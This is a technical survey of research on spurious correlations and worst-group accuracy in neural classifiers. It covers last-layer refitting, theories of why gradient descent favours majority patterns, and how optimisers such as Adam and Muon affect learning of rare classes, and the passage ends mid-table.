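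Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the validation data came from later years than the training data. Group DRO had apparently already found a nearly optimal last layer. Most group DRO networks that trained for too long did badly, but refitting greatly improved many of them, so the later training had not destroyed the information about the core features.

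Penalties on large parameters seem to act on the last layer too. On CelebA, ERM without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, about five points below the best, but the highest after last-layer refitting. This may explain why group DRO needed a strong penalty in the 2019 experiments while last-layer refitting does not.

None of this rules out the average loss as a cause, since ERM trained the last layer as well as the features. But on these benchmarks, the average loss mostly led the model to weight adequate features badly, and changing the objective mostly corrected that weighting.

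### Better base models

Izmailov and colleagues then kept ERM and varied the network. They trained 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of two harder datasets, one of satellite images and one of chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with average accuracy. ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, above the best published results at the time. These results favour the modelling view, because the choice of network affected the features more than the choice of training method.

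Before refitting, the same networks had much lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, many scored about 20%, and worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy. On CelebA, the best of the 78 reached only 51%, so using a stronger network and changing nothing else left the failure largely in place there. ERM can do better on CelebA, since Idrissi and colleagues had reached 79.7% with a carefully tuned ResNet50.

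The X-ray dataset is also an exception to the last-layer explanation. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images show a chest drain, which treats the condition. Refitting the last layer often did not help there. Izmailov and colleagues think the original last layers already weighted the features properly.

### Transformers, convolutional networks and pretraining data

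Across their experiments, Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information across them. Transformers have a reputation for being more robust, and they cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds for a transformer called ViT-B/16, without any refitting. But ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet22k, a much larger dataset than the ImageNet1k used for the usual ResNet50. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network, reached 88.9% after pretraining on ImageNet22k and some further training on ImageNet1k.

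ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B/16, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and got practically the same result, which removes the main reason for crediting the transformer architecture.

Pretraining matters even when the architecture stays fixed. Izmailov and colleagues started the same ResNet50 from random weights, from supervised pretraining on ImageNet1k, and from three methods that pretrain on the same images without labels. They trained each version by ERM and refitted the last layer. The randomly initialised network was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, but was only somewhat worse on CelebA. Supervised pretraining did best, with the label-free methods close behind. Pretraining was also crucial for BERT on MultiNLI, but the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

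Extensive pretraining does not always make refitting unnecessary. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) froze the features of a large vision transformer from CLIP, a family of models pretrained on captioned images, and trained a linear classifier on Waterbirds by ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, no better than for a typical ResNet50. Training the last layer differently raised it to 80.5% with the same features. This is strong evidence that better representations do not remove the failure by themselves.

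### What the balanced examples contribute

Refitting the last layer also changes the objective and the information available. A balanced set gives every group the same total weight, so the new classifier minimises a different average than ERM does. The set also adds examples. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, and refitting adds another 133. Standard group DRO uses those 133 only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group labels should use them to fit a better model. That is good advice for an engineer, but the comparison with ERM still doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer.

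Another of their experiments does separate the effect of refitting from the effect of the data used for it. They fitted two last layers to the same frozen ResNet50, one on ordinary photographs from nine broad classes and one on photographs with randomly exchanged backgrounds. The layer fitted to ordinary photographs was right on 86% of new images with exchanged backgrounds and 92% of images with a black background. The layer fitted to photographs with exchanged backgrounds did significantly better on both. The improvement therefore came from using data in which the background no longer predicted the class, rather than from refitting alone.

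The examples in the balanced set should preferably be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training examples worked significantly less well, presumably because the network had already memorised many of them.

Delzer and Bender show how much the procedure depends on its balanced set. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each minority group, and the validation sets had only two per minority group. They trained ResNet18 networks from random weights. To give every correction method the same data, they refitted the last layer on 32 of the training images, which they acknowledge probably made refitting less effective.

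It raised worst-group accuracy in eight of nine cases but took it above 61% only once, on a dataset of ovarian follicles where the balanced set had 372 images. The method that Delzer and Bender found most consistent, which adds altered copies of the images, also retrains only the last layer. The table compares the two in five of the nine cases, by worst-group test accuracy in per cent:

| Task and spurious feature | Original network | Refitted on balanced training images | Refitted with altered copies |
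|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 88.3 |
| Smiling; watermark, misleading for one class | 1.0 | 1.5 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital, misleading for one class | 42.1 | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Follicle maturity; follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

In the brightness task, the frozen features were good enough for 88.3% accuracy, but refitting on the 32 balanced images could not find the right weights. Refitting on the altered copies could, partly because a second network, trained on balanced data, labeled them. A poor result after refitting may therefore be due to inadequate examples rather than inadequate features. Altered copies do not help in every task, however, and on the tissue slides they lowered the worst group's accuracy.

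### Restricting how the last layer can change

A new last layer has too many free parameters to fit from few examples. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* keeps the old last layer and adds a small correction to it. The method, called MARLA, trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and uses the remaining 20% for the correction. If the network gives an example's correct label a probability of p, the example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)). With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.

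MARLA then finds the k directions in which the weighted features vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the corrected scores are:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = Wh + b + A^{\top} V^{\top} h$$

Only the small matrix A is trainable, and it starts at zero. If k is 10 and there are two labels, A has 20 weights, whereas the last layer of a ResNet50 has 4,096.

The researchers compared MARLA with a version that could change the whole last layer. Neither version used group labels, even to choose settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 69.1% for ERM, 82.0% with an unrestricted last layer and 90.1% with MARLA. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, the figures were 41.7%, 56.4% and 75.3%. This is one of the cleaner results in favour of the modelling view, because restricting the classifier raised accuracy by 8 and 19 points with the same features. The unrestricted version's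 accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CheXpert.

In a synthetic experiment where each of several minority groups needed a different direction in feature space, the restriction recovered worst-group accuracy only when k was at least the number of groups. Choosing directions without the error-based weights brought no improvement for any k, because the directions with the most variation then described the majority.

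MARLA is less impressive when group labels are available for choosing settings, reaching 85.0% on CelebA compared with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues report for ordinary refitting. When the validation data identified only one of the relevant attributes, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine comparisons.

### Editing the features used for refitting

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also freeze the network, but they change the feature vectors on which the last layer trains. Their method, HSFM, starts with the features of a small set of training images, equally many from each class. It then repeats these steps:

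1. Find the validation images in each class with the highest loss.
2. Train the last layer for a few steps on the small set of feature vectors.
3. Measure the loss of the resulting classifier on the difficult validation images.
4. Work out how a change to each feature vector would have affected that loss, and edit the vectors to lower it.
5. After several rounds of editing, update the last layer on the edited vectors.

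For Waterbirds, the small set had 16 images per class. When the researchers used an image generator to visualise edited CLIP features, landbirds on land tended to turn into landbirds on water, and blond women into blond men. The method in effect created minority examples without group labels, although the researchers did use group labels to choose its settings.

HSFM's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, against 92.3% and 88.3% for ordinary refitting. These leads are small, and the CelebA comparison mixes training sets. HSFM used a subset with classes of equal size, while the refitting figures match those from the full dataset. The lead was larger on MetaShift, at 77.2% against 72.8%. The MetaShift training images showed cats and dogs on or near beds, sofas, benches and bikes, while the test images showed cats and dogs with shelves. All 81 validation images also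 showed shelves, so both methods had examples of the new setting, but refitting had very few to learn from.

The most surprising results are in fine-grained classification, where the labels are very similar. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 kinds of car, refitting a last layer on generic ImageNet features gave 32.8% accuracy. HSFM reached 85.1% with the same frozen network, slightly more than the 84.0% of a network trained fully on the cars. Ordinary refitting and HSFM both produce linear classifiers on identical features here, so such a large gap between them needs independent replication. If the result replicates, ordinary refitting can badly underestimate how much information a network's features contain.

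### When the features are missing

Neither MARLA nor HSFM can recover information that the frozen features lack, as both papers acknowledge, but earlier layers sometimes contain that information. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks can discard important attributes towards the last layer. They fit a new classifier to selected features from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

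In other cases, the whole network needs to change. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture when an object's texture and shape disagree, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Kirichenko and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet50 followed the shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Refitting its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the problem here therefore lies in the learned features, and not just in how the last layer weights them.

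*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent learns the spurious feature quickly but barely learns the core feature. A new last layer on such a network would have almost no information about the core feature to use. But the networks trained on Dominoes also started from random weights, and most of them learned the core feature, so the theorem can't describe every network trained from scratch.

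## Why gradient descent learns the majority's pattern first

The memorisation argument assumes that the core feature is noisy, but in Waterbirds the bird determines the label of every image. A classifier that used only the bird could fit the whole training set, so it is not obvious why training should produce a classifier that also uses the background.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this question in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using only tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the core feature predicts every label and has the same distribution in training and in use. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature within each class. The classifier receives the two features as separate inputs. The researchers set these conditions because relaxing any of them can cause failures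 of its own, which they wanted to exclude.

In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the spurious feature, also 1 or −1, matches the label in a share p of the examples. A core weight of 1 alone gives every example a margin of 1. Adding a spurious weight would raise the margin for one group and lower it for the other, so the core weight would have to grow to keep the lower margin at 1. The max-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches on separable data, therefore ignores the spurious feature even if p is 99%. A strong correlation is not enough to cause the failure, at least once training has converged.

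### Geometric skew

Real examples differ in difficulty, unlike the points in this task. Nagarajan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of the images. The more training examples they used, the larger the weights had to be. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they do not explain it formally.

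It follows that classifying a small minority by the core feature takes smaller weights than classifying the whole dataset that way. The researchers call this difference a geometric skew. For example, suppose that the hardest majority example with label 1 has a core value of 1 and a spurious value of 2. The minority is small, so its hardest training example has a core value of 4, with a spurious value of −2. Examples with label −1 mirror these. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, but the max-margin solution has a core weight of 0.4 and a spurious weight of 0.3:

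$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1, \qquad 0.4 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 2 = 1$$

These weights have a norm of 0.5 instead of 1, so the margin is twice as wide. But a new minority example with a core value of 1, as difficult as the hardest majority example, gets an output of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is wrong. The core feature alone would have classified it correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the spurious weight for any of their easy tasks. Let r be the norm needed to classify the minority by the core feature, divided by the norm needed for the whole dataset. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1, then:

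$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When r is 1, there is no skew and the upper bound is zero. As the minority shrinks, r approaches zero and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the spurious feature then changes the output by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose output was 1.

The researchers tested this by adding a two-valued spurious feature to the digits and setting it to mismatch the label on every test example. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as they raised the share of training examples where the feature matched the label from 50% to 100%. A ResNet lost at least about 10 points when they added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 images and the lines' colour predicted the class only in training.

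In a second image experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. When every test photograph was tinted green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to a correlation that people can't see, between the label and part of the difference between the colour channels. Sorting examples by label and visible attribute would not have revealed it.

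### Statistical skew

In the simplest task, the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. With the loss e^(−z), very small steps and weights that start at zero, the outputs for the majority and the minority after training time t are log(1 + 2pt) and log(1 + 2(1 − p)t). The core weight is half their sum and the spurious weight is half their difference. If p is 95%, the weights develop like this:

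| Training time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the majority dominates the updates and the spurious weight grows quickly. Training never removes this weight, and its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and prove that on easy tasks without a geometric skew, the ratio in the last column shrinks like 1/log t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. The effect of loss weights fades at the same slow rate, which makes sense because a larger majority is equivalent to a more heavily weighted one.

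The classifier gets all four kinds of points right because the core weight is always larger than the spurious one, but the statistical skew makes it vulnerable to a stronger spurious feature. If the feature were three times as strong in deployment as in training, the minority's output at t = 100 would be 3.83 − 4.28 = −0.45, and the classifier would get the minority wrong. By t = 1,000 the output would be about 1.7, which is correct.

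To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two versions of each image, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a mismatching one. They built a second training set by duplicating the matching images until they outnumbered the mismatching ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, so any difference between the networks must come from the statistical skew. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature when trained with the duplicates. The tests varied both the strength of that feature and its correlation with the label.

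Longer training therefore helps with a statistical skew but not with a geometric one, because a geometric skew is a property of the solution that training approaches. Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks have no lasting reliance on the spurious feature when both skews are absent.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) describes how learning one feature can prevent a network from learning another. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong label. This probability is about 50% at the start of training. Once the model uses the background to give the right label a probability of 99%, the image has only a fiftieth of its original influence, so the model learns little more from it about the bird.

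In their formal definition, a feature's strength s measures how much it varies in the training data, and z* is the trained network's response to a feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

They prove this for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks that behave like linear models and are trained with a penalty on large parameters.

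The effect can be abrupt. In one small experiment, a network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on one coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

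In datasets with minority examples, though, starvation is only part of the explanation. If a Waterbirds network follows the background with 99% confidence, the 4,555 majority images have a combined influence of about 46 (4,555 × 0.01), and the 240 minority images have about 238 (240 × 0.99). The minority images now dominate the updates and still push the network strongly to change, but it can fit them either by learning to recognise birds or by memorising the 240 images.

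Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the parameters with one on the outputs f(x):

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

Very confident outputs now cost more than they save, so the strong feature cannot reduce an example's loss to almost nothing.

They tested it on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the part of the dataset, but in only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with ERM to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network had still learned the colour. On coloured images without a digit, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ERM network. But it was less confident than the ERM network, so the shape of a digit could outweigh the colour. The researchers caution that every method on this benchmark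 can be tuned on the test distribution.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2% and average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four constants to tune, two for each class.

### Unequal margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a network can fail in this way even when it has fewer parameters than training examples. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input was a core feature that predicted the label perfectly. Another was a spurious feature, ten times as large as the core feature, that matched the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 were noise.

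The model classified every training example correctly. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was still below 40% on test data where the spurious feature matched only 10% of labels. It was right on about 90% of the new majority examples and 30% of the new minority ones. The final training loss was about a billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a solution that fit the training data poorly.

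The model relies more on the spurious feature because of its larger scale. A weight of 0.1 on it changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but adds only a hundredth as much to the squared norm. The model can then memorise the minority examples through the noise inputs, much as in the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed in 2020.

The researchers prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if the minority is small enough and the spurious feature's scale and the number of inputs are large enough. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The number of inputs can be smaller than the training set, but it has to grow faster than the minority. A model can therefore be small for its dataset and still have more than enough parameters to memorise the minority. The model in the experiment had 300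 parameters and only about 100 minority examples to memorise.

Max-margin training allows large outputs for the majority and small ones for the minority, as long as none is too small. Puli and colleagues propose making the outputs equally large instead. In the linear experiment, this gives 1,000 equations for 300 weights. Using the core feature alone solves them, and it is almost certainly the only solution.

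Puli and colleagues use the term "margin control" for losses that encourage equal outputs. One of them, σ-stitch, follows the usual loss up to a chosen output u and then rises, so that outputs of u + 1 and u − 1 have the same loss. Spectral decoupling is another. Puli and colleagues argue that it succeeds by equalising the outputs, because it works on their linear dataset even though that dataset violates an assumption of the original theory.

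The table gives their worst-group test accuracies in per cent. For the first number in each cell, they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For the second, they used no group labels. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that an earlier ERM network got wrong.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
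| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Margin control did best when no group labels were available, which is when engineers need it most. But each figure averages only two runs, and the ERM baselines are not especially strong. Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM networks did better on Waterbirds than any margin-control loss did here. On CelebA, spectral decoupling did about as well as in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, but it beat ERM by 9 points instead of 43 because the ERM network here was much better.

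Tuning may also work partly by controlling margins. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters. The best network came from pass 13 of a run where both were large, and its loss was still about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority. The high learning rate and strong penalty had apparently kept the outputs from growing far apart. This could help explain why published ERM results on CelebA differ so widely.

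Margin control still averages the loss over examples and still uses gradient descent. If the explanation is right, the problem is the shape of the loss on each example, which always rewards a larger output.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

None of these explanations says how much longer the minority takes to learn. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, approach this question by writing the average loss as a sum:

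$$L(\theta) = L_1(\theta) + L_0(\theta)$$

L₁ is the sum of the majority's losses divided by the size of the whole dataset. L₀ is the sum of the minority's losses divided by the same number, so it is small when the minority is small.

Suppose the gradient and curvature of L₀ never exceed τ, and L₁ has curvature of at least δ in every direction wherever its gradient is small. Bachoc and colleagues prove that if τ is small enough compared with δ, and the curvature changes smoothly, the minima of L and L₁ come in pairs at most 4τ/δ apart. Training on all the data then ends close to where training on the majority alone would have ended.

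A small difference in parameters can still matter for the minority. The researchers trained a ResNet18 to tell cars from trucks, with cars making up about 3% of the images. The majority-only solution and the full solution differed by 0.6% of the length of the parameter vector, but training took 469 passes through the data to get from the first to the second.

They then ask where a gradient step on the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. For small steps, this holds wherever the two gradients have a positive inner product, and:

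$$\nabla L \cdot \nabla L_1 \;\ge\; \|\nabla L_1\| \left( \|\nabla L_1\| - \|\nabla L_0\| \right)$$

The step can therefore fail to help the majority only where the majority's gradient is no larger than the minority's, which is at most τ. Under the assumptions above, all such places lie within 2τ/δ of a point where the majority's gradient is zero. Outside these small regions, training helps the majority and may also help the minority, but the theorem rules out harm to the minority only inside them.

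A training path that passes through the majority-only solution needs a minimum time to get there:

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\Lambda} \log \frac{\text{starting distance from the full solution}}{\text{distance between the two solutions}}$$

Here Λ is the largest curvature of L. As the minority shrinks, the two solutions get closer together, so the minimum time grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

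Bachoc and colleagues call such a path "unlucky". In the car and truck experiment, a run that stopped when overall accuracy exceeded 99% took 100 passes. Reaching 99% accuracy on cars took 140 passes from a random start, which is 40% more, and 600 on an unlucky path, which is 500% more.

### A quadratic example

The researchers illustrate the timing with a single parameter x. The majority's loss is lowest at 0 and the minority's at c:

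$$L_1(x) = \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad L_0(x) = \frac{\delta\,(x-c)^2}{2}$$

In this example, δ is the minority's weight. The full loss is lowest at x = δc/(1 + δ), which is about 0.0099c when δ is 0.01. Each gradient step of size 0.01 multiplies the distance to that point by 1 − 0.01 × 1.01 = 0.9899. If training starts at x = −2c, it takes about 525 steps for the distance to fall from about 2.01c to 0.0099c, where x reaches the majority-only solution at 0.

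The last column below gives the further steps needed to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the full solution:

| Minority weight δ | Steps to the majority-only solution | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 525 | 454 |
| 0.001 | 759 | 458 |
| 0.0001 | 990 | 458 |

Making the minority's weight ten times smaller adds about 230 steps to the first phase and almost none to the catch-up phase. Both groups depend on the same parameter, so the majority's curvature sets the speed throughout. This example therefore does not show that a rarer minority takes longer to catch up.

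Catching up also does little for the minority here, since moving from 0 to the full solution lowers its loss by only 2% when δ is 0.01. The two groups need different values of x, and the average loss favours the majority however long training lasts, so a different objective would help where more training would not.

The result changes if the minority has its own parameter, x₂, so that the majority's loss is x₁²/2 and the minority's is δ(x₂ − c)²/2. The minority's loss can now fall to zero, but each step closes only a fraction 0.01δ of the remaining gap between x₂ and c. Closing 99% of the initial gap takes about 46,000 steps when δ is 0.01 and 4.6 million when δ is 0.0001. The theorems exclude this case because the majority's loss does not depend on x₂. But parts of a real network used mainly for a rare class may well behave more like this.

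### Measured delays

Bachoc and colleagues also measured the delay in networks trained from scratch. They cut one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a fraction of its 5,000 training images and kept the others complete. They then counted the passes until overall training accuracy reached 90%, and the extra passes until accuracy on the reduced class did too. The table gives the extra passes as a percentage of the first count, averaged over three runs:

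| Network | Parameters | Class cut to 1% | Cut to 10% | Cut to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450 | 275 | 166 |
| SqueezeNet | 727,000 | 270 | 203 | 150 |
| VGG11 | 9 million | 291 | 171 | 114 |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280 | 152 | 112 |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292 | 164 | 113 |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 157 | 86 | 68 |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145 | 90 | 64 |

For example, if MobileNetV2 reached 90% overall accuracy after 20 passes, it would need another 90 passes to reach 90% on a class with 50 images. The delay disappeared when the class kept 80% of its images. A similar delay appeared with AdamW.

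Larger networks generally had shorter relative delays, but architecture mattered too. MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet are both small, yet their delays were 450% and 270%. Doubling the size of a VGG network hardly changed its delay, but ResNet50's delay was much shorter than ResNet18's.

The percentages measure relative delay, not absolute speed. VGG19 learned the rare class in fewer passes than ResNet50, but its relative delay was longer (280% against 157%) because it had learned the other classes faster still. With a class cut to 1%, the relative delays were only 34% to 70% when the accuracy threshold was 99% instead of 90%, partly because overall accuracy took longer to reach the higher threshold.

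These experiments mostly concern rare classes rather than spurious features. The CIFAR-10 minority is a class. In a test on census data, where the delay was 416%, the minority was women with high incomes, so its definition also included the label. The experiment closest to Waterbirds used satellite images of rivers and motorways, with bluish images as the minority (about 3%). Its delay was 45%, the shortest of the three at the 90% threshold. One experiment cannot show that spurious features cause shorter delays than rare classes, but the 450% figure shouldn't be applied to Waterbirds.

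### Longer training and new examples

All these delays are in training accuracy, which a network can raise by memorising examples. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, although they acknowledge that overparameterised models may rely on spurious correlations. Whether the advice is good depends on accuracy on new minority examples.

Their own results on the census data are discouraging. They trained XGBoost, which builds a classifier from many decision trees, and kept adding trees:

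| Training time (seconds) | Minority, training accuracy (%) | Minority, test accuracy (%) | Overall test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 86.8 |
| 7.7 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 86.8 |
| 38.0 | 79.9 | 59.8 | 86.2 |
| 82.9 | 85.3 | 59.6 | 85.8 |

The first few seconds of extra training helped on new examples. After that, the minority's training accuracy rose another 18 points, while its test accuracy stayed the same and overall test accuracy fell by a point. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ResNet50's accuracy on the rare class also caught up on test images.

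Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 ERM results vary in the same way. Training to convergence instead of stopping early greatly raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds but barely changed it on MultiNLI, although the networks ended up fitting nearly all of the minority's training examples in both datasets.

More minority examples don't guarantee an improvement either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, analyse a network with one hidden layer trained by ERM on several groups, each with normally distributed inputs. Their bounds on training speed and on the error in each group improve when the least spread-out group's share of the data rises, and worsen when the most spread-out group's share rises. In their setup the same rule generates the labels in every group, so the result concerns unusual inputs rather than misleading correlations.

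An engineer who trains for longer therefore needs held-out minority examples to see when learning turns into memorisation. Overall accuracy would be of little use for deciding when to stop. In the census experiment, overall test accuracy was the same after 0.5 and 7.7 seconds, although minority accuracy had risen by seven points.

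## Whether a different optimiser helps minority groups

Training for long enough can end the phase in which the majority dominates the updates, but a different optimiser might shorten that phase. Researchers test this by keeping the same model, data and average-loss objective and changing only the update rule.

### Three updates from one gradient

SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. Spectral descent treats a layer's weights as a matrix W and factorises its gradient as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. It then drops Σ, which gives every direction the same strength:

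$$\text{gradient: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L \qquad \text{sign: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \text{sign}(\nabla L) \qquad \text{spectral: } W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}$$

Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, Adam divides each gradient entry by its own size, which leaves only the sign. AdamW adds a separate penalty on large parameters. Spectral descent similarly simplifies Muon, a newer optimiser that averages past gradients and approximates UVᵀ.

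Suppose that a common pattern contributes 0.95 to the gradient and a rare one 0.05. In the first row below, each pattern has its own weight. In the second, both patterns are spread over all four weights of a small matrix. The other columns show how far one step of size 1 moves the model towards each pattern, with the common one first:

| Gradient matrix | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Spectral descent |
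|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0; 0, 0.05) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| (0.50, 0.45; 0.45, 0.50) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Gradient descent moves 19 times as far towards the common pattern as towards the rare one in both rows. Sign descent treats the patterns equally in the first row, but in the second all four entries are positive, so its update is the same as if the rare pattern did not exist. Spectral descent separates the two patterns in both rows because it works with directions instead of individual entries.

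Normalised gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length, changes the size of the step but leaves the ratio at 19 to 1. No update rule can help if both groups depend on a single parameter and moving it to reduce one group's loss increases the other's. The gradient is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and sign descent moves the parameter a full step in the majority's direction.

The two quadratic examples used earlier to time the minority's learning show the same contrast. When the minority has its own parameter, gradient descent needs tens of thousands of steps or more to close 99% of the gap. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 closes 99% of a gap of length 1 in 99 steps, whatever the minority's weight. When both groups share one parameter, sign descent ends near the same point as gradient descent, so the minority gains almost nothing.

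### Rare words and Adam

The idea that the optimiser matters for rare examples comes from work on language models, where Adam outperforms gradient descent by a larger margin than on other tasks. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, attribute much of this margin to word frequencies. A language model predicts the next word, so each word is a class, and a few words are very common while many are rare.

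Under gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam and sign-based methods were less sensitive to frequency. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced this with convolutional image networks and linear models, so the effect is not specific to text or transformers. They also proved that, for a linear model in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent converges slowly on low-frequency classes and sign descent does not.

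In their linear model, imbalance makes both the gradients and the curvatures unequal, and the two are correlated. The same is true in the two-parameter quadratic example, where the minority's weight multiplies both. Dividing a small gradient by its own size then has roughly the same effect as dividing it by the small curvature, which is how Newton's method speeds up progress in flat directions.

These results are about how fast the training loss falls. Rare words can together make up a large part of a text, so learning them slowly noticeably raises a language model's average loss. The 56 waterbirds on land are too few to noticeably affect the average.

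### Muon and weak patterns

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, work out the learning curves for a linear classifier with the squared loss. Class c has a share p_c of the data, and its examples scatter with variance σ² around a mean of length μ. The means of different classes are perpendicular. If w_c is the strength with which the classifier has learned class c, starting from zero, then after t steps of size η:

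$$\text{gradient: } w_c \approx w_c^*\left(1 - e^{-\eta(\mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2)t}\right) \qquad \text{spectral: } w_c = \min(\eta t,\; w_c^*) \qquad w_c^* = \frac{\mu p_c}{\mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2}$$

For one of their examples (μ = 1, σ² = 0.125, η = 0.01), the formulas give these numbers of steps to reach 90% of the final strength:

| Class share | Final strength | Gradient descent | Spectral descent |
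|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 368 | 72 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 541 | 64 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 708 | 56 |

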